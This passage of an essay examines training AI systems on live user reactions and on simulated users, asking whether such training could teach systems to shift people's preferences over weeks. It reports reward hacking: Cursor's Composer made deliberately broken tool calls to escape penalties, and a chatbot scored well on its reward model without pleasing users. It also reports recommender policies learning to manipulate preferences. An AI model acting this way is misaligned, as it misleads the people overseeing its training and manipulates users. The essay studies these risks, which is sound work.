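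The figures for real conversations are shaky because human annotators agreed only weakly with the automated check of whether a problem had been fixed (a kappa of 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement). The check was much more reliable on replies where the researchers had deliberately introduced errors. On those replies, feedback raised the share fixed from 86% to 96% for the large model and from 43% to 78% for the small one. So feedback contains useful information, but using a complaint to repair one reply is easier than learning from it how to treat the next user.

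Much of the feedback doesn't apply to other users. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, a model shouldn't be trained to give everyone vegan pasta. Don-Yehiya and colleagues' automated filter classified 47.9% of complaints as ones that should change the answer for all users who ask the same question.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, took 15,000 examples from real conversations and split the feedback in each message into separate points. For one of their models, 19% of these points were corrections that should apply to everyone, 43% were preferences that fit only some situations, and 38% gave no reliable guidance. When the general corrections and the situational preferences were learned separately, scores were about two percentage points higher on each of two standard tests than when both were put into the model's default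 behaviour. Pooling therefore makes a model worse when it turns one person's preference into a rule for everybody.

### Biased feedback stays biased

Nie and colleagues had millions of real conversations to learn from, yet they relied mainly on the judgements of paid annotators. They tried predicting several user reactions, including a thumbs-up and whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes. They concluded that these predictions were unsuitable as direct rewards for reinforcement learning, because the chatbot would learn to exploit biases in the predictions.

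Users seldom give a thumbs-up to a clarifying question but often give one to the answer that follows. A system trained on thumbs-up would learn to give long answers without asking what the user meant. People also use thumbs-up differently in romantic role-play and in image generation, so a model can predict ratings well by recognising the type of conversation instead of judging the reply. More data would let the system learn both patterns more precisely.

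The team therefore used the predictions only to help select good replies for training. Even a reward model built from annotators' judgements can mislead. The twelfth version of the chatbot won 70.7% of comparisons with the previous one according to a reward model trained on user conversations, but engagement per active user fell by 2.9% in the live test. The team then treated a win rate above 65% as a warning that the chatbot had learned to score well on the reward model instead of pleasing users.

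### Live training in 2025 and 2026

Some companies now update models on user reactions several times a day. Cursor, which makes a code editor, described two such systems in September 2025 and March 2026. Its Tab model suggests the programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that the model receives a reward when the programmer accepts a suggestion and a penalty when they reject it. In a simplified version, the reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, -0.25 for a rejected one and zero for showing nothing, so the expected reward for making a suggestion is positive only if the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The trained model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

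Composer is Cursor's coding agent for longer tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that after live training, programmers kept Composer's edits 2.28% more often and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. The training requires very large batches because the feedback is noisy.

| System | Data from users | Time between updates | Reaction that supplies the reward |
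|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab | Over 400 million requests a day | 1.5 to 2 hours | Accepting or rejecting a suggestion |
| Cursor Composer | Billions of tokens (pieces of text) per update | About 5 hours | Responses to edits, usually within an hour |
| Meta's character chatbots | Millions of conversations | About a month | Mainly annotators' judgements, followed by a seven-day live test |

Seven of the eight chatbots that Meta released over about nine months improved engagement in seven-day live tests. The largest gains were 8.8% in how widely people used them and 19.4% in how much each active user did. But tests this short can't distinguish a lasting change in what people want from a few days of novelty, and they would miss any effect that takes a month to appear.

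When a system has few options, it can learn from far less data. *What you reward is what you learn* (Song, Okafuji and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot in a public place that chose among six combinations of speaking speed and level of detail. Over 12 days and about 1,400 encounters, the researchers tried three rewards: people's ratings, whether the conversation reached a proper close, and whether it lasted at least two turns. Each reward led the robot to favour different settings.

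*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) reports that training on people's choices between replies works better the more often the model is updated. Retraining from scratch for each update soon takes too much computation, so the paper's method adjusts the existing model as new choices come in.

A model trained on live users also learns to exploit loopholes quickly. Composer learned to make deliberately broken tool requests when it was likely to fail at a task, because Cursor discarded those examples and never penalised them. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Both tricks worked immediately, and the engineers noticed and corrected them. A slow change in what programmers want would be much harder to spot in the same data, but the training also does little to reward the model for causing one.

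At one update every five hours, Composer could go through about 1,750 versions in a year, compared with 13 for a system that waits four weeks for each outcome. Cursor can update this often only because its rewards arrive so soon. Jackson and colleagues want each batch of data to come from the version they are about to update, or one very close to it, because older data make training less reliable. If the reward were whether a programmer was still using Cursor four weeks later, the model would have changed about 134 times by the time the reward arrived. Cursor would have to keep some users on an old version for four weeks or train on data from a model it had replaced weeks earlier.

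## Training against a learned model of users

A system that waits four weeks for each outcome can complete only about 13 rounds of learning in a year. It could avoid the wait by practising on simulated people, because a computer can generate a month of their reactions in moments. But practice helps only if the simulated people change as real people do, and the system needs data to learn how real people change.

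### From logs to simulated weeks

A company starts with logs of what people saw and how they reacted. It trains a user simulator to predict each reaction from everything that came before it. A policy then interacts with the simulator instead of people. The policy chooses an action, the simulator generates a reaction, and both become part of the simulated person's history for the next step. After a simulated month, the training algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the total reward and starts again. Researchers call this model-based reinforcement learning.

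With a learned model of users, only computing power limits the number of weeks a system can simulate. Testing every ten-step sequence of five options on 310 people each would take 3 billion real people, but a simulator needs only a large amount of computation. Strategies whose later steps depend on earlier ones also become quick to learn, because each round takes minutes instead of months.

However, a simulator can't add information about people that the logs don't contain. Suppose the logs come from 620 people, half of whom used a warm chatbot for a month while the other half used a cold one. If the data were as noisy as in Kirk and colleagues' experiment, the estimated effect on interest in AI companionship would typically be off by about 2.1 points, compared with a true effect of about 5.8 points. A simulator trained on these logs would reproduce that error, no matter how many simulated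 users the company ran.

The company still needs data, then, but it needs them to learn how people change instead of to search for a policy. How much this saves depends on what the company is willing to assume. Suppose a chatbot can be either warm or cold on each of twenty days, which gives about a million possible schedules. If each warm day adds its own fixed amount to a person's later interest in AI companionship, the simulator needs only twenty numbers to predict the effect of every schedule. If all the days also count equally, it needs only one. Spreading the 5.8 points evenly over the twenty days gives these requirements:

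| Treatment in the logs | What the simulator assumes | People needed to detect the effects |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's chatbot is warm throughout or cold throughout | Every day counts equally | 620 |
| Warm or cold at random each day | Every day counts equally | 12,500 |
| Warm or cold at random each day | Each day has its own effect | 250,000 |

The first kind of log needs the fewest people because it compares the two most different treatments, a month of constant warmth and a month of constant coldness, but it can't be used to tell whether some days matter more than others. None of the three would reveal an effect that depends on one particular schedule unless enough people happened to get that schedule. Otherwise, the simulator would predict nothing unusual for that schedule, and a policy could train in the simulator indefinitely without finding the effect.

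### Ten thousand short histories

In their 2022 paper on preference shifts, Carroll and colleagues tested whether a policy could learn to change users' preferences by training on a simulator learned from ordinary logs. Real logs don't record preferences, so the researchers invented "true" users whose preferences they could check. They trained the simulator only on what the recommender offered and what each user chose, which is what a real company would see.

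Each true user's preference is a direction on a circle, and so is each item. Engagement is the cosine of the angle between them, so a perfect match scores 1. At each step, the recommender offers a selection of items and the user picks one, usually one close to their preference. The user then expects future selections to look like this one, and their preference tends to move towards preferences that would make those selections more enjoyable. Carroll and colleagues adapted this rule from an economic theory in which people partly choose their own preferences.

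They also made users choose less randomly when their preferences are near 80° or 270°, which lets a recommender get more engagement from them, especially at 270°. All users start near 130°, and under random recommendations most drift towards 80°. A recommender therefore has to pull them towards 270° to get the highest reward.

The logs contained 10,000 sequences of ten steps, and the simulator trained on 7,500 of them, or 75,000 choices. In half of the sequences, the recommender offered a random selection at every step. In the other half, it offered an even mix of all content 80% of the time and a random selection otherwise. The simulator was a small neural network that predicted a user's next preference from their history. A known rule turned that preference into probabilities for the next choice, and training compared those probabilities with what the user chose.

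The simulator estimated preferences nearly as well on sequences it hadn't trained on as an exact calculation that used the true rule for how preferences change. It also roughly reproduced how 1,000 users would drift if they saw only the even mix, a policy similar but not identical to the one that produced half of the logs.

Carroll and colleagues then trained several policies and measured total engagement with the true users. They also scored the same choices by the users' initial preferences. A low second score means that users ended up choosing things they wouldn't originally have liked.

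| Policy | Engagement | Engagement judged by initial preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, trained on the true users | 5.71 | 1.99 |
| Long horizon, trained on the true users | 7.49 | −0.08 |
| Long horizon, trained in the simulator | 6.40 | −1.24 |
| Long horizon with a penalty for shifting preferences, trained in the simulator | 5.48 | 5.61 |

The policy trained on the simulator beat the short-sighted policy, but it gained only about 39% as much as the policy trained directly on the true users. It moved users away from their initial preferences at least as strongly, so the simulator's errors reduced the reward the policy got from influencing users but not how much it influenced them.

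The simulator predicted an engagement of 6.49 for the policy trained inside it, close to the real figure of 6.40. But it predicted only 5.58 for the policy trained on the true users, when the real figure was 7.49. More training in the simulator would not have led to this better policy, because the simulator predicted lower engagement for it than for the one already found. The simulator probably underestimated its engagement because the policy pushes people persistently in one direction, and the mostly random logs contained few histories like that. The simulator also underestimated how far this policy moved people, so a company using it to check for manipulation would have been falsely reassured.

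The last row of the table shows a more encouraging result. Training in the same simulator with a penalty for moving people away from their initial preferences, or from where they would have drifted under random recommendations, produced a policy that mostly left preferences alone. Engagement was 0.92 points lower as a result.

We can't infer much from this experiment about how much data real people would require. The true users were simulated, all followed the same rule and were subject to no outside influences. The simulator was given the correct choice rule, and although it still worked with a moderately wrong one, larger errors made its estimates worse. A company that only wanted clicks could do without the rule, since it would need to predict clicks, not preferences. The policies could choose from only six selections and received running estimates of each user's preferences to speed up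 training. Carroll and colleagues also deliberately chose a setting in which manipulation was rewarded.

The changes in preference were also very large. A shift from 130° to 270° within ten steps is close to a reversal. If each step had a tenth of the effect relative to the noise, learning it equally well would take roughly 100 times as many sequences, or 750,000. Carroll and colleagues expect that real users might require "a lot more (and more diverse) data".

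### What the logs have to contain

Sattar, Jedra and Dean (2024), in *Learning Linear Dynamics from Bilinear Observations*, analyse how much data it takes to learn a rule of change when every recommendation both measures a preference and alters it. In their model, the preference state x and the reaction y follow

xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Buₜ + wₜ

yₜ = uₜᵀCxₜ + zₜ,

where u is a list of p features describing the recommended item. A determines how much of the current preference persists, B how the item changes it, and C how strongly a person with a given preference reacts to a given item. The other two terms, w and z, are noise.

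A learner can estimate how each of the last L items affects the user's reaction to the current one. If each item has p features, this means estimating p²L numbers. L has to cover the period over which earlier items still matter. With ten features and one recommendation a day, an influence that halves every day falls below 5% of its initial value within five days, so the learner has to estimate 500 numbers. If the influence halves every 30 days, it takes 130 days to fall that far, and the learner has to estimate 13,000.

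The logs must contain at least as many reactions as there are unknowns. In Sattar and colleagues' experiments, the error peaked when the two numbers were equal and fell steadily as the number of reactions grew further. One person giving one reaction a day would take 36 years to supply 13,000, so a company has to combine data from many people and assume that they all change according to the same rule. Sattar and colleagues prove a guarantee that requires even more data, by a factor that grows with L. Beyond that amount, the error falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of reactions.

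The logs also need to cover each user for long enough. A few thousand month-long histories may be enough to estimate a large effect of a recommendation a month later, but that effect can't be estimated from one-day histories, even with a million of them.

The theory also assumes that the recommended items are chosen at random. This keeps a learner from attributing people's existing tastes to earlier recommendations, as it might with ordinary logs. But purely random choices rarely give anyone a month of consistent recommendations, so the logs should also include people assigned to different recommendation policies for weeks at a time.

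A user simulator can make wrong predictions if it is trained on labels taken from the end of an interaction. *Controllable User Simulation* (Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a shop assistant that recommends a good item to half its customers and a bad one to the rest. The good item sells to 80% of the customers who see it and the bad one to 20%, so half of all customers buy something. Suppose a simulator learns to play customers using a label for whether they eventually bought something. If half of the simulated customers start with the label "buyer", an assistant that always recommends the good item will appear to sell to only half of them, when it should sell to 80%.

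The same thing would happen if a company labelled people by whether they had become attached to a chatbot after a month. The simulated people would become attached or not regardless of what the chatbot did, so a policy trained on them could learn nothing about how to cause attachment.

Tennenholtz and colleagues recommend using only facts fixed before the conversation, or having the simulator update the user's state at each turn based on what has happened so far. They also trained simulators on nine shopping assistants, with a description of each, and tested them on four new ones. The simulator that used both the updated state and the descriptions matched real customers most closely, though the conversations were only a few turns long.

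A simulator may not make good use of long user histories. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation*, followed 200 users of Kuaishou, the Chinese video app, for three months. They traced 180 purchases and similar decisions back through the logs, and more than 60% depended on something the person had seen or done more than three days earlier. Yet giving language models more of a person's history, from 16,000 up to 128,000 tokens, didn't consistently improve their predictions. The history did matter, since replacing it with another person's made one model's predictions no better than chance.

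### Right about every session and wrong about the month

In some simulators, researchers specify slow preference change by hand. In *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (2022), for example, a rating is the match between an item and a person's preference, plus noise, and each exposure then shifts the preference slightly. The researchers choose the size of that shift, but a company that wants to learn it from logs can easily miss the shift.

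Suppose people rate a chatbot's warm replies at 50 on average on the first day, and the average rises by 0.2 points with each further day of warm replies. Neutral replies always average 54, and individual ratings have noise of 15 points. A company trains a simulator on one-day sessions from a month of logs, without recording which day each session came from.

The simulator learns that warm replies get an average rating of about 53, which is always within about 3 points of the true average. Its typical error on a single rating is 15.1 points, and a simulator that included the drift would have an error of 15.0, so testing them on individual sessions would hardly distinguish the two.

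Over several months, they lead to opposite policies. A policy trained for ninety simulated days in the session-based simulator learns to give neutral replies, because warm ones score 53 every day. If the drift continued, warm replies would average 59 over those ninety days and reach 68 by the end. Simulating more days can't correct the mistake, because the simulator starts every day from the same state.

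The simulator could learn the drift if it were given each person's full history, but including the drift reduces the squared error by only 1.3%, so ordinary training only weakly favors learning it. A better test would be to run the simulator for a month and compare its final average rating with that of real users. Even if people also differed from one another as much as they did in Kirk and colleagues' experiment, the average from 1,000 users would be accurate to about 0.8 points, which is enough to detect that the simulator's average is 3 points too low.

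Some published simulators have this limitation by design. *SARDINE* (Deffayet, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) simulates users who get bored with a topic or become more interested in things they click on. But every session starts with a new user, so a policy can learn to exploit these changes only within a session.

A system can have a very large dataset and still not be trained on slow effects. For example, *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a paper partly from ByteDance, describes a simulator trained on 435,000 examples selected from a dataset of 636 million events from 2.5 million users of a short-video platform. Each example included a history of 150 events, and the simulator was trained to predict whether a person would like, share or dislike the next video and what they might comment.

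A second model then proposed several items for the same person, and the simulator predicted a rating for each. Real logs can't provide this comparison, because a person's history changes as soon as they see the first item. But the reward was only the predicted reaction to the next item, so the training was still myopic. The histories may also be short in calendar time. The Kuaishou users averaged about 90 actions a day, so 150 events would cover less than two days.

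### Language models as long-term users

Language models make it easier to build simulated people with memories and changing goals, and researchers published many of these simulators in 2026. Most cover either a single conversation or a long period in which the system does not influence what the person wants.

*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator of users in single conversations, trained on about 130,000 real conversations with ChatGPT. Before each user message, the simulator generates the user's private thoughts and a rating of the assistant's last reply. Assistants trained with these ratings as rewards were about as good as those trained with a separate judge, and training them took less than half the computation. However, the private thoughts in the training data are another language model's guesses, based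 on reading the conversations. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) simulates a user whose request changes from turn to turn and ends as a problem with a known answer, so a program can check the result.

Other simulators carry information from one session to the next. The users in *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) start with a profile based on a real person's history. They remember their recent choices and their full simulated history, and periodically reflect on that history to update the profile. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) keeps a record of facts about each user and changes it over time, so a user might gradually lose interest in a favourite film director. The user in *Ask Now, Use Later* (2026) takes part in learning sessions with an assistant but has no long-term preferences of their own. *LifeSim* (2026) simulates a person's thinking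 and the course of their life to test personal assistants.

*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) based its simulated changes on real measurements. The researchers asked 160 people to rate their preferences seven times over 13 weeks and to report on events they had planned, such as trying something new. After 17.5% of the events, between two and five of six related preferences had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Some of those moves may not have been real changes, since people's ratings also vary for no particular reason. The researchers then generated six months of conversations for each of 360 simulated users, with a 15% chance that each life event would change some preferences.

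They used the conversations to test whether language models could identify a user's current preferences. The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, was right 52.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Models often chose a preference that the user had since abandoned. A system would have to keep track of a user's preferences to change them over months, and these models did so poorly even when given the whole history.

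| Simulator | Time span | Can the system's actions change what the user wants? |
|---|---|---|
| Naous and colleagues | One conversation | Only within the conversation |
| *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* | One conversation | No, the final request is fixed in advance |
| *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* | Repeated cycles with no fixed length in days | Yes, through the user's memory and reflection |
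| *Ask Now, Use Later* | Separate sessions | No |
| *From Recall to Forgetting* | Weeks to months | No, the simulator schedules the changes |
| Li and colleagues' *HorizonBench* | Six months | No, only life events do |

A policy trained on the HorizonBench users could learn to adapt to changes in their preferences but not to cause them. The users in the recommender simulation can change in response to what they see, but how fast they change depends on what a language model infers from a list of past choices. Nobody measured that speed in real people, and running more simulation cycles wouldn't make it more accurate.

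Computing power is a smaller obstacle. HorizonBench's six-month histories average about 163,000 tokens each, so simulating a million users for that long would take roughly 163 billion tokens. That is a lot, but Cursor already uses billions of tokens from real users for each update of its coding agent.

These simulators lack data on how a system's own behaviour changes people over weeks. Kirk and colleagues' randomised, month-long experiment produced such data. A large company could easily collect far more, but the simulator would learn only about the kinds of influence the company had thought to vary.

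## How far simulated users differ from real people

Small errors in predicting what someone will do tomorrow can make a simulator badly wrong about next month, because each simulated day builds on the errors of the day before. If its next-day predictions are off by at most 1%, its prediction of a person's total reward over 30 days can be off by as much as 4.35 out of 30.

### How daily errors add up

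The 1% refers to total variation, the largest gap between any event's probability in the simulator and its true probability. If someone has a 71% chance of opening an app tomorrow and the simulator puts it at 70%, the gap for that event is one percentage point. Suppose total variation is at most e, whatever condition the person is in today, and each day's reward is between 0 and 1 and depends on their condition.

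Now follow a real person and a simulated copy who start in the same condition and face the same policy. We can match up their random choices so that the chance of their parting ways on any given day is at most e. After t days, the chance that they have parted is at most te. They earn the same reward while they are together, and their rewards differ by at most 1 once they have parted, so the expected difference on that day is at most te. Adding this up from t = 0 to H − 1 gives

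e × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + (H − 1)) = eH(H − 1)/2.

With e at 0.01 and H at 30, the result is 4.35.

This slightly overstates the danger, because a pair that has already parted can't part again. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, use the fact that the pair is still together after t days with a probability of at least (1 − e)ᵗ. The limit then becomes

H − (1 − (1 − e)ᴴ)/e,

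or 3.97 out of 30. They also show that no smaller limit is possible. Imagine someone who opens an app every day and earns a reward of 30 over the month. If the simulator gives them a 1% chance each day of quitting for good, it predicts a total of only 26.03.

That example is a worst case. The simulator makes the largest error allowed every day, always in the same direction, and each mistake loses the full daily reward for the rest of the month. Real errors partly cancel out, and people often return to their usual habits. If a pair that had diverged had a 20% chance each day of matching again, the largest possible error would fall to about 1.2. But a lasting change in preference keeps the pair apart. For example, a simulator that misses the small chance that someone becomes attached to a chatbot today will mispredict that person's behavior for weeks.

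The simple limit on the error grows roughly with the square of the simulation's length, reaching 17.7 out of 60 for a two-month simulation. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives this growth as the reason some researchers kept their simulated runs to fewer than ten steps. Ten daily steps would keep the error below 0.45 out of 10 but leave out most of a month-long change.

A company that uses its simulator to pick a policy can lose up to twice the limit, or nearly 8 points out of 30, because the simulator may overrate the chosen policy and underrate the best one. A policy that changed preferences and so raised the average daily reward by 0.05 would gain only 1.5 points over the month. A company using a simulator with daily errors of 1% might find that policy, but the theory doesn't guarantee it.

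An error of 1% would also be very good. To estimate a probability near 50% with a standard error of one percentage point, a company needs about 2,500 observations of people in the same situation. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) compares simulated survey answers with real ones and reports average total variation between 3% and 6%, depending on the model and the questions. These are errors in predicting a group's answers to one question, so they aren't directly comparable with errors in predicting a person's next day. But if daily errors were 5%, even Lobel and Parr's limit would be more than 14 out of 30.

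*A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) suggests that learned simulators often go wrong more because of large errors in single steps than because those errors accumulate, since the usual training doesn't directly minimise total variation. The errors also tend to be larger under a policy unlike those in the training data, as with the most manipulative policy in Carroll and colleagues' 2022 experiment.

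### Simulated customers are too easy to please

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares simulated users with real people on τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent handles requests from customers of an airline and a shop. A language model normally plays the customer. The researchers recruited 451 people to play the customer instead, with three separate groups covering all 165 tasks, and then ran 31 simulators on the same tasks with the same agent.

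An index from 0 to 100 summarises the results by averaging six scores, which cover how users write, share information, handle uncertainty and react to errors, how often the agent succeeds with them, and how they rate it afterwards. The groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Its score for writing style was 45.1, compared with 87.4 for people.

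Simulated customers were more cooperative than real people. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite, compared with 15% of people's messages. Just 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. Simulated customers tended to give their name, email address and order number at once, while real people waited for the agent to ask. The simulated customers also used less accusatory language and were more likely to try another approach. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators.

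Simulated ratings were also too positive. GPT-5.1 overestimated how human the agent seemed by 55% of the rating scale, and the overall quality of the conversation by 18%. It also overestimated how willing people would be to use the agent again, the survey question closest to retention. A system trained to retain simulated users could therefore learn very little about why real users leave.

Making the simulators more realistic was difficult. Zhou and colleagues wrote a prompt for GPT-5-mini based on their findings and tried it on 50 tasks. With this prompt, some of the model's behaviour became more human, but its overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Four models that other researchers had trained to imitate people scored between 46.9 and 67.2, below most of the better general models.

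The true gap may be larger than these figures, because the human participants were also role-playing. Someone who has lost their own money on a cancelled flight may be less patient than someone following instructions in a paid study. On the other hand, the index weights style heavily, and a simulator could write unnaturally and still react correctly to what matters for training.

### Whether training carries over to people

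Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained assistants against different simulators, then had real people use the assistants. One simulator was a language model instructed to play a user. The other was the same model, trained further to predict what real users had written in WildChat, a large collection of conversations with ChatGPT.

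Each assistant started from the same small model and practised in simulated conversations of up to five exchanges. Two other language models scored each conversation, and training reinforced the behaviour that scored well. The researchers then asked 283 people to write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with two assistants side by side, choosing the better reply at each turn.

| Assistant's training partner | Score with role-playing simulator | Score with fitted simulator | Wins against untrained assistant, judged by people |
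|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.5 | 60.9 | n/a |
| Role-playing simulator | 88.5 | 72.9 | 50.6% |
| Simulator fitted to real conversations | 88.7 | 82.5 | 58.1% |

Training the assistant against the role-playing simulator raised its score by 20 points with that simulator and by 12 points with the fitted one, but produced no detectable improvement for real people. The 95% confidence interval for its win rate against the untrained assistant was 46.5% to 54.9%, so a small improvement is still possible. The assistant trained against the fitted simulator clearly beat the untrained one, with a confidence interval of 54.3% to 61.8%, and won 57.3% of comparisons with the assistant trained against the role-playing simulator.

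The advantage of training with the fitted simulator also grew during a conversation. When that simulator played the user, both kinds of assistant did worse in later turns, but the one trained with role-playing users declined much faster. It had never practised on the vague or difficult follow-up messages that real users send, so each one took the conversation further from its training. This could be a much bigger problem over a month of conversations than over five turns.

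Larger simulators produced better assistants only if the simulators had learned from real conversations. On WildBench, a test made from real users' requests, the trained assistant's win rate over the untrained one was 67.9% with a fitted simulator of 7 billion parameters, 68.4% with 14 billion and 75.0% with 32 billion. Increasing a role-playing model from 14 to 32 billion parameters gave no statistically significant gain. A more capable model may write more fluently when playing a user, but without the mistakes real users make.

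These results seem to conflict with those of Zhou and colleagues, who found that specialised simulators did worse than general models. One specialised simulator, UserLM-8B, learned from WildChat much as Suh and colleagues' fitted simulator did, but scored only 62.0 on the index. Zhou and colleagues blame its limited ability to follow complicated instructions. Simulating a customer who needs to change a booking requires more of that ability than simulating someone writing a story. A simulator's resemblance to people in one setting is evidently a poor guide to how useful it will be for training in another.

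Suh and colleagues' results are good evidence that some training in simulation transfers to people. They are weaker evidence about influence, because the reward came from models judging the quality of the help, and the people chose replies immediately. If a simulator also supplies the reward, it has to judge replies as people would. Naous and colleagues found correlations of only 0.38 to 0.40 between their simulators' ratings and real users' ratings of 909 conversations about maths and writing. They used WildBench to test the assistants trained on the simulators' ratings, but didn't check whether real users preferred those assistants.

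### Right on average, wrong about individuals

Simulated people often predict the average result of an experiment well. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4 to simulate participants in 70 American survey experiments. The simulated effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the 476 real ones, at least as good as forecasts by experts and lay people. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) notes that the correlations were low for field experiments and for differences between demographic groups.

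Predicting how particular people will answer is much harder. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, built simulations of more than 1,000 Americans from two-hour interviews. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports that these simulations matched people's answers to a long-running social survey 83% as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later, and 66% as well on economic games. Simulations given only demographic facts scored 74% on the survey, which suggests that much of the accuracy came from knowing how people with similar demographics usually answer.

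In a harder test, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025, *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*) gave a language model each person's answers to more than 500 questions, then compared this "digital twin" with the person on 164 new outcomes. The twins' accuracy was 0.748 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A model given no information about the person scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629. For a typical outcome, the correlation between people's answers and their twins' was only 0.20. The twins' answers also varied less than real people's did.

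Even the averages were off by 0.35 standard deviations, so a twin-based average is about as accurate as the average answer of eight to ten real people. That error is as large as the difference in how engaging Kirk and colleagues' participants found a warm chatbot compared with a cold one after a month of use. The error cancels out in the comparison if it is the same for both chatbots, but nothing ensures that it is.

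A simulation can get an average effect right without predicting individual people's answers. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) re-examined twelve experiments with digital twins. In one, the wording of a question changed people's answers by 0.76 standard deviations and the twins' by 0.94. But among people who saw the same wording, the correlation between their answers and their twins' was 0.003. The average effects were also unreliable, with only seven of the twelve simulated effects going in the right direction.

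Digital twins provide little information about which people are susceptible, so a system that singles those people out, as Williams and colleagues' model did, would have to learn who they are from real users' reactions. A system that treats everyone alike needs only an estimate of each policy's average effect.

### Very few tests cover more than a few days

Most of these comparisons involve single answers or conversations lasting minutes. Park and colleagues retested people after two weeks, but only to measure how consistent they were, and nobody tried to change their preferences in between. *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (2026) describes simulating studies that follow people over time as an unsolved problem, partly because language models are weak at modelling how one event depends on earlier ones.

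*Benchmarking Psychological Dynamics in Generative Agents* (Vaid and Whillans, 2026) comes closer to testing gradual change. In it, 36 language models played 300 invented employees over six workdays and reported each day on their engagement, creativity and trust in their team. The models usually got the direction of known relationships right (84.3% on average), such as whether a personality trait goes with higher or lower engagement. They were much worse at reproducing how a person's different feelings rise and fall together, and larger models weren't consistently more realistic.

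For a simulator of slow change, the most important quantity is how much of today's state carries over to tomorrow. Vaid and Whillans simulated employees over six days, which is too few to measure this well, and they treat their result as only a rough indication. They compared the simulated employees with published averages rather than with real people who went through the same six days.

They also report from earlier work that simulated people tend to drift towards an average personality over long conversations. A simulated user who starts out disliking small talk might come to enjoy it because the model has stopped following its assigned character. Researchers could mistake this drift for a change in preference, and a system could learn to exploit it.

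*SocioVerse2* (2026) simulates public opinion over longer periods and compares the results with observed trends. One run simulated 19,235 people over 15 steps and used about 275,000 language model calls. But matching a trend doesn't show what would have happened under a different policy. According to the paper, claims about real causes and effects need outside evidence.

Kirk and colleagues' month-long experiment would be a much better test. A simulator would have to reproduce both how the warm chatbot's lead in engagingness shrank and how people grew sadder about leaving it. The simulator must not have seen the results, because it might just repeat them.

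### Correcting simulated answers with real ones

A small number of real answers can remove a simulator's bias. Suppose a company has digital twins of millions of users and wants to know the average of some outcome Y after a month. It measures Y for n real users and compares each result with the twin's prediction, Ŷ. It then estimates the average as

(average of λŶ over all the other twins) + (average of Y − λŶ over the n real users).

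The second part corrects the first. If every twin's prediction is three points too high, the error appears in both parts with opposite signs and cancels. The number λ determines how much weight the twins get, and setting it to zero leaves the ordinary average of the real users.

With a very large number of twins, almost all the remaining noise comes from the second part. The best choice of λ reduces that part's variance from σ²/n to (1 − ρ²)σ²/n, where σ is the standard deviation of Y and ρ is the correlation between real and predicted outcomes. The company therefore needs at least 1 − ρ² times as many real users as it would without the twins. If it has only N other twins, the fraction of real users saved falls from ρ² to ρ²/(1 + n/N).

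Detecting the effect of a warm chatbot on interest in AI companionship took about 310 people per group. Twins could reduce that number as follows:

| Correlation between people and their twins | Largest possible saving | Real people needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.1% | 310 |
| 0.2 | 4% | 298 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 233 |
| 0.8 | 64% | 112 |

The correlation has to hold among people who got the same chatbot. If the twins predict only that warm chatbots raise interest on average, they don't reduce the noise.

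Current twins are near the top of the table. In Wang and colleagues' twelve experiments, the median correlation was 0.028 and the highest was 0.26, which would reduce the number of participants needed by at most 6.7%. The twins couldn't make up for a 10% shortage of participants, which takes a correlation of about 0.32. The researchers then tried a question that should have been easier, about how Democrats and Republicans think the other side sees them. The best model, GPT-5.4, reached an average correlation of 0.22.

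A company may do better with ordinary records of past behaviour, and a twin is useful only if it adds something to them.

Simulated users help more when a company has almost no data to begin with. *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (2026) estimates how many real observations a simpler statistical model would need to predict as well as a language model does. It would need about 20 to predict hourly wages and 600 to predict home ownership. Not having to collect a few hundred observations would help a small study a great deal but would hardly matter to a platform with millions of users.

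Correcting the simulator with data from real users also brings back the four-week wait that simulation was supposed to avoid, and the correction applies only to the policy those users experienced. The simulator may make different errors on a new policy, particularly one chosen because it did well there.

### Which tactics survive the move to real people

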